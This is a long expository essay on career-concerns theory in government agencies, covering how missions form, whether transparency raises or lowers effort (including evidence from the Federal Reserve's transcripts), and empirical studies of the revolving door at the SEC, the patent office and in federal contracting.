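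Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) returned to the subject in *Multitask Agency Problems*, a short review of research on people with several tasks, which ends with the question of how best to group tasks into jobs. Holmström and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, had treated this grouping as an important way to control incentives. In one of their examples, a production worker earns a piece rate and so has little reason to look after the machine. If someone else can maintain it, the problem shrinks or disappears. The piece rate is an explicit incentive, but reassigning a task could also protect a duty that career concerns lead people to neglect.

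Separating tasks is not always better. Kaarbøe and Olsen compared a hospital that makes one doctor responsible for research and another for treatment with one that makes the two doctors jointly responsible for both. A shared result reveals less about either doctor, so joint responsibility weakens each doctor's career incentives. Sometimes this loss is large enough that the hospital should separate the jobs. In other cases, doctors with separate jobs would be too eager to impress, and sharing the work restrains them.

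### Wilson's neglected duties

The cases in Wilson's *Bureaucracy* seem at first to confirm this. Besides the diplomats and admirals, the passage Tirole quotes describes CIA officers who worry too little about counterintelligence and drug enforcement agents who play down physicians' improper prescriptions. Power engineers at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, think harder about efficient generators than about conservation. Air Force fighter pilots regard air transport as "a homely stepchild".

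The admirals best fit the idea that officials settle on a single mission because of expectations about what counts. They spent their careers on aircraft carriers and can probably recognize good work on one, but a young officer who does brilliant work on a minesweeper cannot count on them to notice. Minesweeping is not obviously harder to judge than carrier command, so those expectations could explain its neglect.

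Embassy security and counterintelligence are less clear examples of neglect caused by self-fulfilling expectations. Success in both often means that nothing happens, and a quiet year may be due more to luck than skill. Outsiders would therefore struggle to identify talent at these tasks even if everyone worked hard at them. Officials with career concerns would neglect them for that reason, even without self-fulfilling expectations.

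davekasten describes another of Wilson's cases, in which inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration concentrated on clear-cut violations of safety rules, which were easy to write up but had minor consequences. They gave less attention to health hazards, which were more serious but hard to measure. This focus resembles a single mission, but a wish to demonstrate talent wouldn't explain it if any inspector can spot a missing guardrail. The inspectors may have wanted a steady count of violations to show a supervisor, or to avoid arguments with employers.

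Personal taste could also explain several of the cases. People who become fighter pilots presumably like flying fighters and would neglect transport even if nobody's promotion depended on it.

Using these cases as a test also raises a more general difficulty. Wilson chose them to illustrate the drawbacks of a strong mission, so they would not include an agency that balanced two duties well. They also show each agency with only one mission, whereas the theory's distinctive claim is that the same agency, with the same staff and tasks, could have settled on a different one. Testing that claim would require similar agencies with different missions, or an agency whose mission changed while its tasks stayed as easy to judge as before. Dewatripont and colleagues use a looser kind of test in their 1999 paper, comparing their predictions with stylized facts, or broad patterns, about bureaucracies.

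### How an agency comes by its mission

The US Forest Service is the closest example of an agency that changed its mission. Gifford Pinchot, who led it from 1898, used training and tight management to make its staff responsible for managing forests, rather than studying them and teaching people how to use them. Tirole cites Pinchot as a leader who gave an agency a clear mission when its official one was vague. The case is not a clean test of the theory, because training also changes what people are good at and what they care about.

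Tirole used an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling to explain why a leader's words could matter. When people need to coordinate and several outcomes are possible, they often settle on the one that stands out, even if the reason it stands out seems irrelevant. A law, a constitution or a charismatic boss can make one task stand out both to officials and to those who judge them, as J. Edgar Hoover did at the FBI. Wilson thought the Social Security Administration's clear goal, to "pay benefits on time and accurately", worked well. When a mandate has several goals, officials and those who judge them don't know how much each one counts.

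A small reward can also lead officials to settle on a single mission. The Tennessee Valley Authority's statutes required it to produce power at the lowest cost, and Tirole suggested that doing so might bring an immediate benefit, such as less trouble from Congress. In the two-task example, the lawyer is indifferent between the tasks, so even a tiny bonus for economic quality would end a composite mission. Outsiders who knew about the bonus would expect every lawyer to concentrate on economics and would judge them accordingly. The economic mission could then survive even if the department withdrew the bonus.

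An established mission is much harder to change. If outsiders already judge lawyers only by their wins, a unit of effort spent on winning adds 0.81 to the lawyer's discounted future wages, and a unit spent on economics adds nothing. A bonus for economic quality would have to exceed 0.81 per unit of performance to get the lawyer to work on economics instead. Governments would therefore find it easier to steer a new agency than an old one.

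In Gibbons and Murphy's model, bonuses replace a weak career concern. Here, according to Kaarbøe and Olsen's summary of the 1999 results, stronger pay incentives may also strengthen career incentives when effort multiplies the effect of talent. The change can be gradual within an existing equilibrium, or it can affect which equilibria are possible.

Immediate pressures can also pull officials away from a mission. Wilson observed that prison officers put their energy into controlling inmates, whether their official mission is rehabilitation or deterrence. An officer who loses control of a cell block has an immediate problem. Tirole concluded that officials will pursue the mission only if career concerns outweigh such short-term incentives.

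The theory does not determine which equilibrium an agency will reach. With the same staff, tasks and pay, the lawyers in the two-task example could concentrate on winning, concentrate on economics, divide their effort equally or do nothing. The model does not favor the outcome that is best for the public. Laws, leaders and small rewards make some missions more likely, but Tirole discussed them only informally. An agency's mission is therefore hard to predict with this theory, though easy to explain afterward.

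The range of possible missions also depends on how tasks compete for effort. In the example, work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. Suppose instead that each task has a separate cost of effort, so that the total is a₁²/2 + a₂²/2. With the same numbers, any mix of efforts satisfying a₁² + a₂² = 0.65 is an equilibrium, including uneven ones, and a slight preference for one task shifts effort only slightly. The case for expecting a single mission is therefore strongest when two duties compete for the same hours of the same people.

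### Why officials turn down new work

Many officials are proud of their missions, although they should resist every mission if accepting one leaves them 0.45 worse off. Tirole suspected that this discrepancy depends on whether officials know their own ability. If they do, very able officials want a chance to prove their ability. Less able officials then have to accept missions too, because refusing would reveal that they are less able, and with luck they may still do well.

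He sketched an example in which officials know their talent and each unit of effort costs 1. With a mission, an official with talent θ chooses an effort of δθ/2 and gets δθ/2 above the fixed wage. Without a mission, every official would get δθ̄ above it, so only those with more than twice the average talent are better off with the mission. If δ is 0.9 and average talent is 1, an official with talent 3 gets 1.35 with a mission and 0.90 without one. An official of average talent gets 0.45 with a mission and would prefer to have none, but still has to put in effort to prove an ability that is only average.

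Based on this reasoning, Tirole conjectured but did not prove that officials resist new tasks when they are unsure of their own ability. Announcing a mission is a signal that outsiders can interpret in different ways, so this model also has several equilibria. His example does not strongly support the conjecture either, since most officials in it would prefer to have no mission even though they know their ability exactly.

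Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, took the opposing view that bureaucrats maximize their bureau's total budget. He contended that the things a bureaucrat might want, including salary, power, public reputation and ease of managing the bureau, all increase with the budget. Even bureaucrats who mainly want to serve the public would seek a larger budget, since it would help them make changes.

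In Niskanen's model, a bureau also has unusual bargaining power because it makes the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a whole program for a whole budget. The bureau can therefore expand until the program's total cost equals its total value to the public. In his numerical example, a competitive industry would produce 100 units, and a bureau facing the same demand and costs would produce about 167. An agency like this should welcome almost any new duty that comes with money.

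Wilson's cases suggest that a larger budget doesn't always bring bureaucrats the other things they want. Disability benefits expanded the Social Security Administration's job, but they also brought constant conflict with Congress and made the agency harder to manage. According to davekasten, the armed services accepted lower budgets in exchange for less oversight by the Pentagon, and the Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp program, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

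Budget maximization was already the part of Niskanen's model that critics attacked most often. Miller and Moe noted the critics' suggestion that bureaucrats might pursue other goals, such as spare resources, alongside or instead of large budgets. As adambrown.info's *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians* explains, Niskanen later replaced the total budget with the discretionary budget, which is what remains after an agency has paid the cost of producing its output. This version could accommodate the food stamp case, because most of the money for such a program presumably goes straight to recipients, and losing it would reduce the department's discretionary budget only slightly.

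The refusals are therefore evidence against the original budget-maximizing bureaucrat, but they do not all support Tirole's conjecture. The Agriculture Department already ran food stamps and had had a chance to learn how well it ran them. The armed services gave up money for autonomy, which The Regulatory Review lists among the things Wilson's executives try to preserve. The FBI's agents expected poor results from narcotics work whatever their talent. The Social Security Administration is the best match, since its staff had proved that they could pay pensions on time but had no such record in deciding who was disabled. But disability work was also more adversarial, and staff might have disliked it even if they were sure they could do it well.

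## Does telling outsiders more about officials make them work harder?

When an agency tells outsiders more about its officials, the officials may work harder, work less hard, or not change their effort, as Dewatripont and colleagues showed in the first of their 1999 papers. The basic model suggests that they would work harder, because officials in that model put in more effort when luck has less effect on their record.

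They began with a condition that covers many kinds of record, not only those that add up talent, effort and noise. Let f be the probability of a particular record, and f_a the rate at which that probability changes as effort increases. In equilibrium,

ψ'(a*) = δ cov(θ, f_a / f)

The ratio f_a / f, called the likelihood ratio, is the proportional change in a record's likelihood when the official works a little harder. It is positive for records that effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The covariance measures how closely this ratio moves with talent. It is large when the records that effort makes more likely are also the ones talented officials tend to have, because effort then makes an official look talented. If the covariance is zero, working a little harder does not improve the official's reputation.

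The Justice Department lawyer's record has a mean of θ̄ + a and a variance of σθ² + σε². For a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is the gap between the actual and the expected record, divided by the variance:

f_a / f = (y − θ̄ − a) / (σθ² + σε²)

The gap is luck plus the difference between the lawyer's talent and the average. Luck is unrelated to talent, so the covariance of the gap with talent is σθ². Dividing this by the variance of the gap gives λ, the weight employers put on the record in the basic model.

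Almost the same condition applies to a performance contract, with the value of the official's pay in place of talent. But the employer chooses how pay depends on the record and can leave out any new measure that would weaken incentives, so better information never hurts. Outsiders use whatever helps them judge talent, and nobody can make them ignore a measure that gives the official less reason to work.

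### What to publish about a lawyer

Dewatripont and colleagues found two kinds of information that leave effort unchanged. The first is information that the official cannot influence once outsiders know the record. Suppose the lawyer's next job requires courtroom skill and a foreign language, and the two abilities are unrelated. Publishing an old language test score changes what employers think of the lawyer, but it does not change how they read the court record, so winning cases helps the lawyer's job prospects as much as before.

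The second is information that adds nothing to what the record already shows about talent. If the department publishes a rough log of the lawyer's hours, employers attribute a low figure to careless record-keeping, because they think they already know how hard the lawyer works. They do not change their opinion of the lawyer's talent. The log could still be useful in a performance contract, which rewards effort rather than talent.

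Other information does change effort, raising or lowering it depending on what the information is about. With both variances at 1 and δ at 0.9, the lawyer's effort was 0.45. Suppose employers also see a law school exam that measures the same talent with an error variance of 1. They are now less uncertain about the lawyer's talent, so they rely less on the record and effort falls to 0.30. If they instead learn how lenient the judges were, and this halves the noise variance, effort rises to 0.60. An agency that wants its staff to work harder should therefore publish information about the circumstances in which they worked rather than about their qualifications.

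Information can also reward people for doing less. Dewatripont and colleagues give the example of a machine that wears out with use. If employers see only the machine's condition, its operator can look skilled by running it less.

### Pass or fail

Their best-known example shows that a vaguer report can make someone work harder. A student's talent is 0, 1 or 5, each equally likely, and neither the student nor the universities know which. The student's reward is the talent that universities expect after seeing the result. Working adds 1 to the grade but subtracts, say, 0.5 from that reward.

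If universities see the exact grade and expect no work, effort helps only a student with a talent of 0, who gets a grade of 1 and looks like someone with a talent of 1. Students with talents of 1 and 5 who work get grades of 2 and 6, which universities can still match to their true talents. The expected gain of one third is too small to justify the effort, so the student does not work.

Now suppose universities learn only whether the student passed, which takes a grade of at least 1. If they expect no work, they infer from a pass that the student's talent is 1 or 5, which averages 3. An idle student has a two-thirds chance of passing and so expects a reward of 2, while a student who works is certain to get 3. The gain of 1 is more than the cost, so universities would be wrong to expect idleness. If they expect work, everyone passes and a pass is worth only 2. An idle student would risk failing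 and so expect 4/3, which means working gains two thirds, still more than the cost. The only equilibrium is for the student to work.

Pass/fail grading works here because the weakest student who passes gets the same reputation as the best. But everyone passes, so universities learn nothing about who is talented.

The example also depends on the large gaps between the three levels of talent. Dewatripont and colleagues showed that exact grades produce more effort than coarse ones when talent and noise follow smoother distributions, such as the normal. If employers learned only whether the Justice Department lawyer's record was above or below expectations, effort would fall from 0.45 to about 0.29.

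### Seeing the result or seeing the decision

In the models so far, outsiders judge how well someone worked. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) leaves out effort and models experts whose talent is judging a situation correctly. He asks whether an expert's employer should see only the outcome of a decision or also the decision itself.

In a government version of his numerical example, an inspector must decide whether to close a bank. Half of banks are insolvent and half are sound. Half of inspectors are able, though they do not know it. An able inspector always recognizes an insolvent bank but has a 50% chance of mistaking a sound one for insolvent. The other inspectors are guessing in both cases.

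If outsiders learn only whether the decision was right, the inspector does best to follow his own judgment, which gives him a 5/8 chance of being right. Being right raises outsiders' estimate of the probability that he is able from 50 to 60 percent, while being wrong lowers it to 33 percent.

Suppose outsiders also see the decision, and still believe that inspectors follow their own judgment. They would then estimate the probability that the inspector is able as follows:

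| Decision | The bank was insolvent | The bank was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Close it | 67% | 50% |
| Leave it open | 0% | 50% |

Closing the bank never makes an inspector look worse than leaving it open, and it makes him look much better if the bank was insolvent. An inspector who thinks the bank is sound still sees a one-third chance that it is not. His reputation will average 56 percent if he closes it and 33 percent if he leaves it open, so he closes it. Outsiders can work this out, and they stop treating a closure as a sign of ability. This leaves an equilibrium in which inspectors ignore their own judgment and all make the same decision, because outsiders would take a different one as a sign of incompetence. Inspectors are then right half the time instead of 5/8 of the time, and outsiders learn nothing about who is able.

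This is worse than the exam that reduced the lawyer's effort, because employers at least learned more about the lawyer's talent from the exam. Here the public gets worse decisions and also learns less about the people making them.

Inspectors conform only if one judgment is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able inspectors mistook a sound bank for an insolvent one no more than a quarter of the time, leaving a bank open would also show some skill. Inspectors could then follow their own judgment in public, and outsiders would learn more by seeing the decision. Prat points out that outsiders always want to see a decision once it has been made, and that they would learn most from it in exactly the cases where they should have promised not to look.

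In this model, only the fear of being proved wrong deters officials from conforming, so letting outsiders see a decision can do more harm when they are less likely to see its result. Prat therefore expected governments to keep decisions confidential until people can judge their effects. He noted that more than thirty countries had open government codes, all of which allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. This fits his theory, but governments may also want secrecy for less admirable reasons.

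Other assumptions lead to different distortions. Experts who know how able they are may take unusual positions to look confident. In the model in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, committee members of low ability vote in public for their original view even after discussion has led them to think it is wrong. Theory alone therefore cannot predict how openness will affect a particular committee.

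### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The main evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks. All take part in the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one time.

Staff had taped the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said when they expected the public to read it.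 After five years a transcript is of little use to traders, but it can still affect a member's reputation.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use the episode this way. They studied 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after the change. Formal votes would have shown little of this, because members often argued for one policy and then voted for another. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, counted dissent in 7.5 percent of official votes over the same years. Her corrected figures show that, in discussion, voting members disagreed with Greenspan's interest rate proposal 11.8 percent of the time (originally reported as 28 percent) and non-voting members 19.3 percent (originally 34 percent). There were fewer than 200 disagreements in about 1,200 stated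 opinions, which is a small number for measuring a decline.

The before-and-after comparison may also reflect changes in the economy, which went through a recession and a recovery in these years. Members may have disagreed less because they had less to disagree about.

### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this problem by comparing members at the same meetings. Career concerns should be strongest for people whose ability is still uncertain, so openness should affect newcomers more than veterans. They measured experience as years spent anywhere in the Federal Reserve system. Their main sample was the 19 members in office when the news broke, observed for four years before and four years after. They controlled for each member's usual way of speaking and for anything that affected everyone at a given meeting.

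They also analyzed two parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members present their views of the economy, which they have had weeks to prepare. In the second, they respond to the chairman's policy proposal. More preparation should show up mainly in the first part, and more conformity in the second. To measure what members talked about, the researchers used an algorithm that groups words that tend to appear together into topics.

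The average member began using 53 percent more numbers in the economic discussion. In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions, as if reading from a script.

Each figure in the next table shows how much more a newcomer's behavior changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the change. The last column repeats the calculation for an imaginary change in October 1990, when nothing relevant happened.

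| Measure | Actual change, 1993 | Imaginary change, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used, economic discussion | +48% | +48% |
| Time on data topics, economic discussion | +24% | −18% |
| Numbers used, policy discussion | +78% | −27% |
| Statements, policy discussion | −34% | −19% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −52% | −24% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | +3.5% | −0.1% |

All of the 1993 figures are statistically significant and none of the 1990 figures are. Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics than before when discussing the economy, and a narrower range when discussing policy. Hansen and colleagues concluded that openness made newcomers prepare more thoroughly and made them more reluctant to stand out.

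To find out which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how well each member's choice of topics predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, and their influence on Greenspan's topics at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent relative to veterans', depending on the method. The researchers took this as a sign that newcomers were contributing more information overall, but did not claim that monetary policy improved.

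### How far to trust the result

The evidence for extra preparation is weak. The imaginary change appeared to produce the same 48 percent increase in members' use of numbers as the real one. Hansen and colleagues attributed this to chance because the estimate was imprecise, and the other two measures of quantitative talk moved in the opposite direction in 1990. Still, the result casts some doubt on one of their main findings. Quoting figures is also an imperfect sign of effort. A member who expects an audience may ask staff for more statistics, or may just read out more of those already in the briefing papers.

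The evidence for conformity is also limited, because the last row of the table shows predicted dissents rather than recorded ones. The prediction is based on how much members discussed the topics that had accompanied dissent in Meade's data. When Hansen and colleagues used the dissents that Meade and Stasavage had recorded, newcomers still seemed to become more agreeable than veterans, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in predicted dissents also lost significance when the algorithm sorted words into 70 topics instead of 40. The drop in newcomers' statements and questions is larger, but someone who speaks less often is not necessarily hiding an opinion.

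Other objections matter less. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short remarks and exaggerated the average changes. Editing would not explain the gap between newcomers and veterans unless editors treated them differently. Four members had learned of the transcripts before October 1993, but leaving out those four made the estimated effects larger. Members might also have moved their real arguments to private conversations. Greenspan visited the governors before meetings, but the results were stronger among the regional presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk to him informally.

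*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) studies the same episode using 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008, and compares governors with regional presidents. Before the change, 29 percent of governors' interest rate recommendations differed from the chairman's by at least a quarter of a point. Afterward, the share of such recommendations fell by about 10 percentage points for governors and by at most 4 for presidents. This supports Meade and Stasavage's finding over a much longer period.

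They disagreed, however, about what less dissent means. In their statistical model, each member recommends a tighter or looser policy without knowing for certain whether the economy is in a boom or a recession, and some members habitually lean toward one policy. The model suggests that publicity led them to restrain these leanings to look competent and unbiased, and that this outweighed the harm from conformity. Recommendations became less accurate in booms but more accurate in recessions and overall. The authors inferred accuracy from the pattern of members' opinions because they could not observe which recommendations were correct.

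Iaryczower and colleagues also doubted that effort was the main issue, because governors and presidents have large staffs to gather information for them. Their model assumes that each member was equally well informed before and after 1993, so it could not be used to detect better preparation.

If publicity encourages preparation but discourages open debate, a committee could publish the parts of its meetings that members prepare in advance and keep the rest private. Hansen and colleagues point to the Bank of England, whose monetary policy committee debated freely on the first day of its meetings and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting.

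## Who are officials trying to impress?

In the models so far, everyone who reads an official's record is looking for the same kind of talent. Real officials may have several audiences that want different things.

Tirole gave the example of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. Its staff emphasize the legal side of a case if lawyers are handling it and the economic side if economists are. He suggested that the lawyers want to show law firms their legal skill, while the economists want to impress other economists in universities and consulting firms.

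A variant of the basic model shows how the audience officials want to impress can determine their mission. Suppose legal and economic talent are unrelated, so that winning cases is evidence only of legal talent and choosing economically sound cases is evidence only of economic talent. With δ at 0.9 and all variances at 1, a lawyer who will certainly move to a law firm gains 0.45 in discounted wages from each unit of effort spent on winning, and nothing from effort spent on economics. The lawyer therefore spends 0.45 units of effort on winning and none on economics. An economist who expects to join a consulting firm puts the same amount of effort entirely into choosing economically sound cases.

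These missions are more stable than those in Tirole's two-task example, which depended on what outsiders expected. A law firm pays for legal talent whatever it thinks the official was trying to do, so a speech by a new boss would not change the lawyer's mission. The result also holds if the two talents are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, a law firm would put a weight of about 0.47 on wins and 0.13 on economic quality, and the lawyer would still do best to concentrate on winning.

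### Professions and the law

Dewatripont and colleagues found that a profession can give an agency a sense of mission, and the same example helps explain why. An official who is equally likely to join a law firm or an economic consultancy gains only 0.225 from a unit of effort on either task, because half the time the next employer will not care about it. Total effort is then 0.225, half of what it would be if the official were sure to stay in one profession. When everyone in a job belongs to the same profession, they share an audience that can recognize good work.

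The FTC's history fits this account loosely. In *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy*, Pitofsky (1981), then an FTC commissioner, reviewed a book by Robert Katzmann about how the agency chose its antitrust cases. In the early 1960s, when lawyers dominated the agency, about 89 percent of its competition cases accused firms of price discrimination under the Robinson-Patman Act, which the agency interpreted literally. By the late 1970s, economists had more influence and the figure was 6 percent. By then the FTC had also brought major cases against the oil, breakfast cereal and photocopier industries.

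However, Pitofsky attributed the early caseload to a vague populist belief that big companies would use their power to squeeze small ones, rather than to lawyers' ambitions. The agency had also acquired new leaders and a much larger budget after public criticism by Ralph Nader's campaigners and a committee of the American Bar Association. Even the economists' influence may not have worked through their careers, since their training may have led them to prefer economically sound cases whether or not another economist would read the file.

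A professional mission serves the law well when colleagues admire the work the law calls for, but they can easily admire other work instead. Pitofsky warned that overly aggressive antitrust enforcement could discourage large firms from improving their products, so a lawyer could win a case that colleagues admired but that left consumers worse off. An economist could design a sound case against a monopoly, and the case could then take many years in court. Both lawyers and economists would put less effort into duties that their colleagues don't judge them on, such as answering complaints promptly.

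Such a divergence can still be useful. Elsewhere in his lecture, Tirole argued that government may make better policy when officials act as advocates for particular causes, because their competition brings out the evidence on each side. The FTC's commissioners may learn more from a lawyer and an economist who disagree than from two officials who each try to balance both considerations, but only if the commissioners listen to both advocates.

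### Two predictions about the revolving door

Professional colleagues usually have little stake in how an official treats any particular company, but a future employer may have a large one. The revolving door is the movement of staff between an agency and the companies it regulates, or the firms that represent those companies. Critics fear that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a well-paid job after government as an implicit bribe, which a firm will offer if lax regulation is worth more to it than the job costs.

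The opposite prediction is that officials enforce the law harder to show what they can do. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) models this with officials who can spend time on technical expertise or on contacts inside the agency. Officials have a reason to build expertise if firms hire for it, which makes them better regulators before they leave, but they will network instead if firms hire for contacts.

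In another version of Che's model, officials learn nothing useful on the job, but firms want able people and judge ability by enforcement results. Officials therefore enforce more aggressively to look able. The agency loses its best people to industry, but it still gains from letting officials move there because everyone works harder while at the agency.

Che even found a possible benefit in corruption. An official who hopes to make a deal with a firm to keep quiet about a violation must first find the violation, and the deal may then fall through. For example, if the prospect of a deal raises the chance of discovery from 30 to 60 percent, and fewer than half of the attempted deals succeed, the public learns of more violations than it would from an honest but less diligent official.

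A small change to the basic model shows what decides between toughness and leniency. Let y now measure how tough the official's enforcement is. Suppose the next employer pays v for each unit of expected talent, but κ less for each unit of toughness because toughness costs it money. Effort then satisfies

ψ'(a*) = δ(vλ − κ)

where λ is again the weight that employers give to the record. With v at 1, κ at 0 and the usual numbers, effort is 0.45. If κ is 0.2, effort falls to 0.27. If κ is 0.5, the official has no reason to make any effort, and above that the official gains by deliberately going easy.

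Toughness therefore improves an official's job prospects when employers value talent, when enforcement is good evidence of that talent, and when the employer does not suffer much from the enforcement. An employer that wants only influence over the official's former colleagues places no value on talent (v = 0), so skillful enforcement will not impress it.

### Lawyers at the securities regulator

The best-known evidence for toughness concerns trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58 percent were still at the SEC, 31 percent had joined private law firms and 11 percent had gone elsewhere.

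The researchers used three signs of tough enforcement: the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. They ignored whether the SEC won, because 93 percent of cases ended in a settlement, and settling can signal either strength or weakness. They controlled for the severity of the violation, the size and condition of the company, and each lawyer's education and experience.

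Lawyers who later joined a law firm obtained higher damages than the rest in cases with damages, but their cases were no more likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against a chief executive. The pattern was clearer when the researchers compared the firms the lawyers joined. They estimated how much each firm would value SEC experience by counting how often it had defended clients against the SEC in the sample. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on this measure was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive, though the last result was only weakly significant.

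Some results pointed the other way. Among SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington, where they had the best access to senior officials, were associated with fewer criminal proceedings than those based elsewhere. There was no such difference in damages or in charges against chief executives. Damages were also lower when the defendants' law firms had hired many former SEC lawyers. This may mean that the SEC's lawyers favored old colleagues, or that former SEC lawyers are good at defending clients.

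Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge a chief executive. This could be a favor to industry, but it could also be because lawyers who already have a job offer have less to prove. The researchers found no clear difference between lawyers' last-year cases and the same lawyers' earlier cases, but this comparison included only 15 lawyers.

Holmström's model suggests that newer lawyers should try hardest to impress, but deHaan and colleagues found no difference between lawyers who left relatively early in their careers and those who left later. This result fits poorly with the career concerns explanation in particular.

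The study also covers only what happened after the SEC had filed a civil case. A lawyer who wanted to please industry could do more by dropping an investigation or choosing an administrative proceeding, which usually brings milder penalties. The researchers could not observe these decisions, and their evidence about them is indirect at best. They looked at scandals that attracted heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly ignore, and found no sign that lawyers compensated by going easy later.

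Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, examined how the study measured career incentives and the quality of enforcement. She called it interesting and creative but judged its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". Her verdict seems too harsh on whether lawyers who left for specialist firms had generally been soft in court, since the data give little sign that they had, but it is fair on whether the prospect of those jobs made them tougher.

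### Patent examiners and their future employers

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found strong evidence of leniency at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover. Many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors, where they earn considerably more. The firm's and examiner's names both appear on the cover sheet of the office's letters, so each knows who the other is.

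The researchers linked more than a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to a firm that later hired them. The lower figure comes from comparing how the same examiner treated different firms and adjusting for differences between the firms. The patent office assigns applications within each specialist group roughly at random, so examiners could not have picked the easy ones.

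An examiner might also favor a firm because it writes good applications, and later join it for the same reason. Several findings count against this:

- The extra patents received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.
- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work.
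- The extra leniency toward future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years when private employment was growing strongly and 7.4 in years when it was weak.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old college, while those who stayed did not. People often look for work near where they studied, and an examiner chooses a college before seeing any applications.

None of this requires an explicit deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann thought that examiners might avoid annoying someone they were about to ask for a job. They did not conclude that the office should ban such moves. Patents granted by examiners who later left generally received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents, except when the examiners were dealing with possible employers. The prospect of a better job may make these examiners more careful in most of their work, or better examiners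 may be more likely to leave.

The SEC and patent studies are easier to reconcile once we consider whom an official's toughness hurt. No lawyer in the SEC sample joined a law firm that he had faced in a case. A lawyer's toughness hurt other firms' clients, so κ was probably close to zero for the eventual employer. A patent examiner's future employer, by contrast, was often the firm applying for the patent. Toughness hurt that firm and may not have revealed much talent.

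The same person can follow both incentives. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes a study by Elisabeth Kempf of 245 credit analysts at the ratings agency Moody's. Investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings were accurate, but an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. These analysts worked for a private company, so the result may not apply to government.

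### What firms are paying for

Emery and Faccio studied whether former officials help companies win government contracts. They collected the career histories of about 420,000 people in top positions at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018, and found that more than half of the companies employed someone who had worked at one of 187 federal agencies. After a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. Appointing people who had left the agency longer ago made no difference.

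The researchers concluded that companies mainly pay for up-to-date knowledge, which in their definition includes personal connections. But the chance of winning a contract was already 75 percent higher in the year before the appointment. The companies may have hired these officials to carry out contracts they had already won, or to reward the officials for help in winning them. Explicit exchanges of favors for jobs do happen. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, went to prison after inflating the price of an aircraft lease from Boeing, her future employer. But Emery and Faccio found no sign that the contracts won before the appointments came from the most powerful officials, who were best placed to grant such favors.

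Even if companies pay for knowledge, the public may not benefit. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after appointing a former official, and the resulting price increases were 24 percent larger. This happened mainly with simpler contracts, so the complexity of the work does not explain it. In terms of Che's model, an official preparing for such a job might study how to get more money out of the agency, which would do little for the agency's work.

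Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, found that senior regulators build "bureaucratic capital" through active regulation and enforcement. They interpret this as a way of signaling competence to future employers. A less flattering possibility is that officials who write complicated rules create demand for people who understand them. Emery and Faccio found that companies appointed 10 to 29 percent more former officials after those officials' agencies substantially increased the rules they imposed on the companies.

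Other officials seem to prepare for industry by regulating less. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) summarizes a study of 22 million federal employment records. Federal employees face restrictions on later jobs only if their salary exceeds a threshold, and the study found that unusually many earned just below it. These employees had apparently given up pay to avoid the restrictions. The regulators among them pursued fewer enforcement actions and reduced the cost of complying with many rules.

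This method has an advantage over the SEC study because it identifies people who want to keep the option of outside jobs before anyone knows who will leave. But it still compares people who made different choices, and someone content to earn less than the threshold may also be less eager to take on difficult cases.

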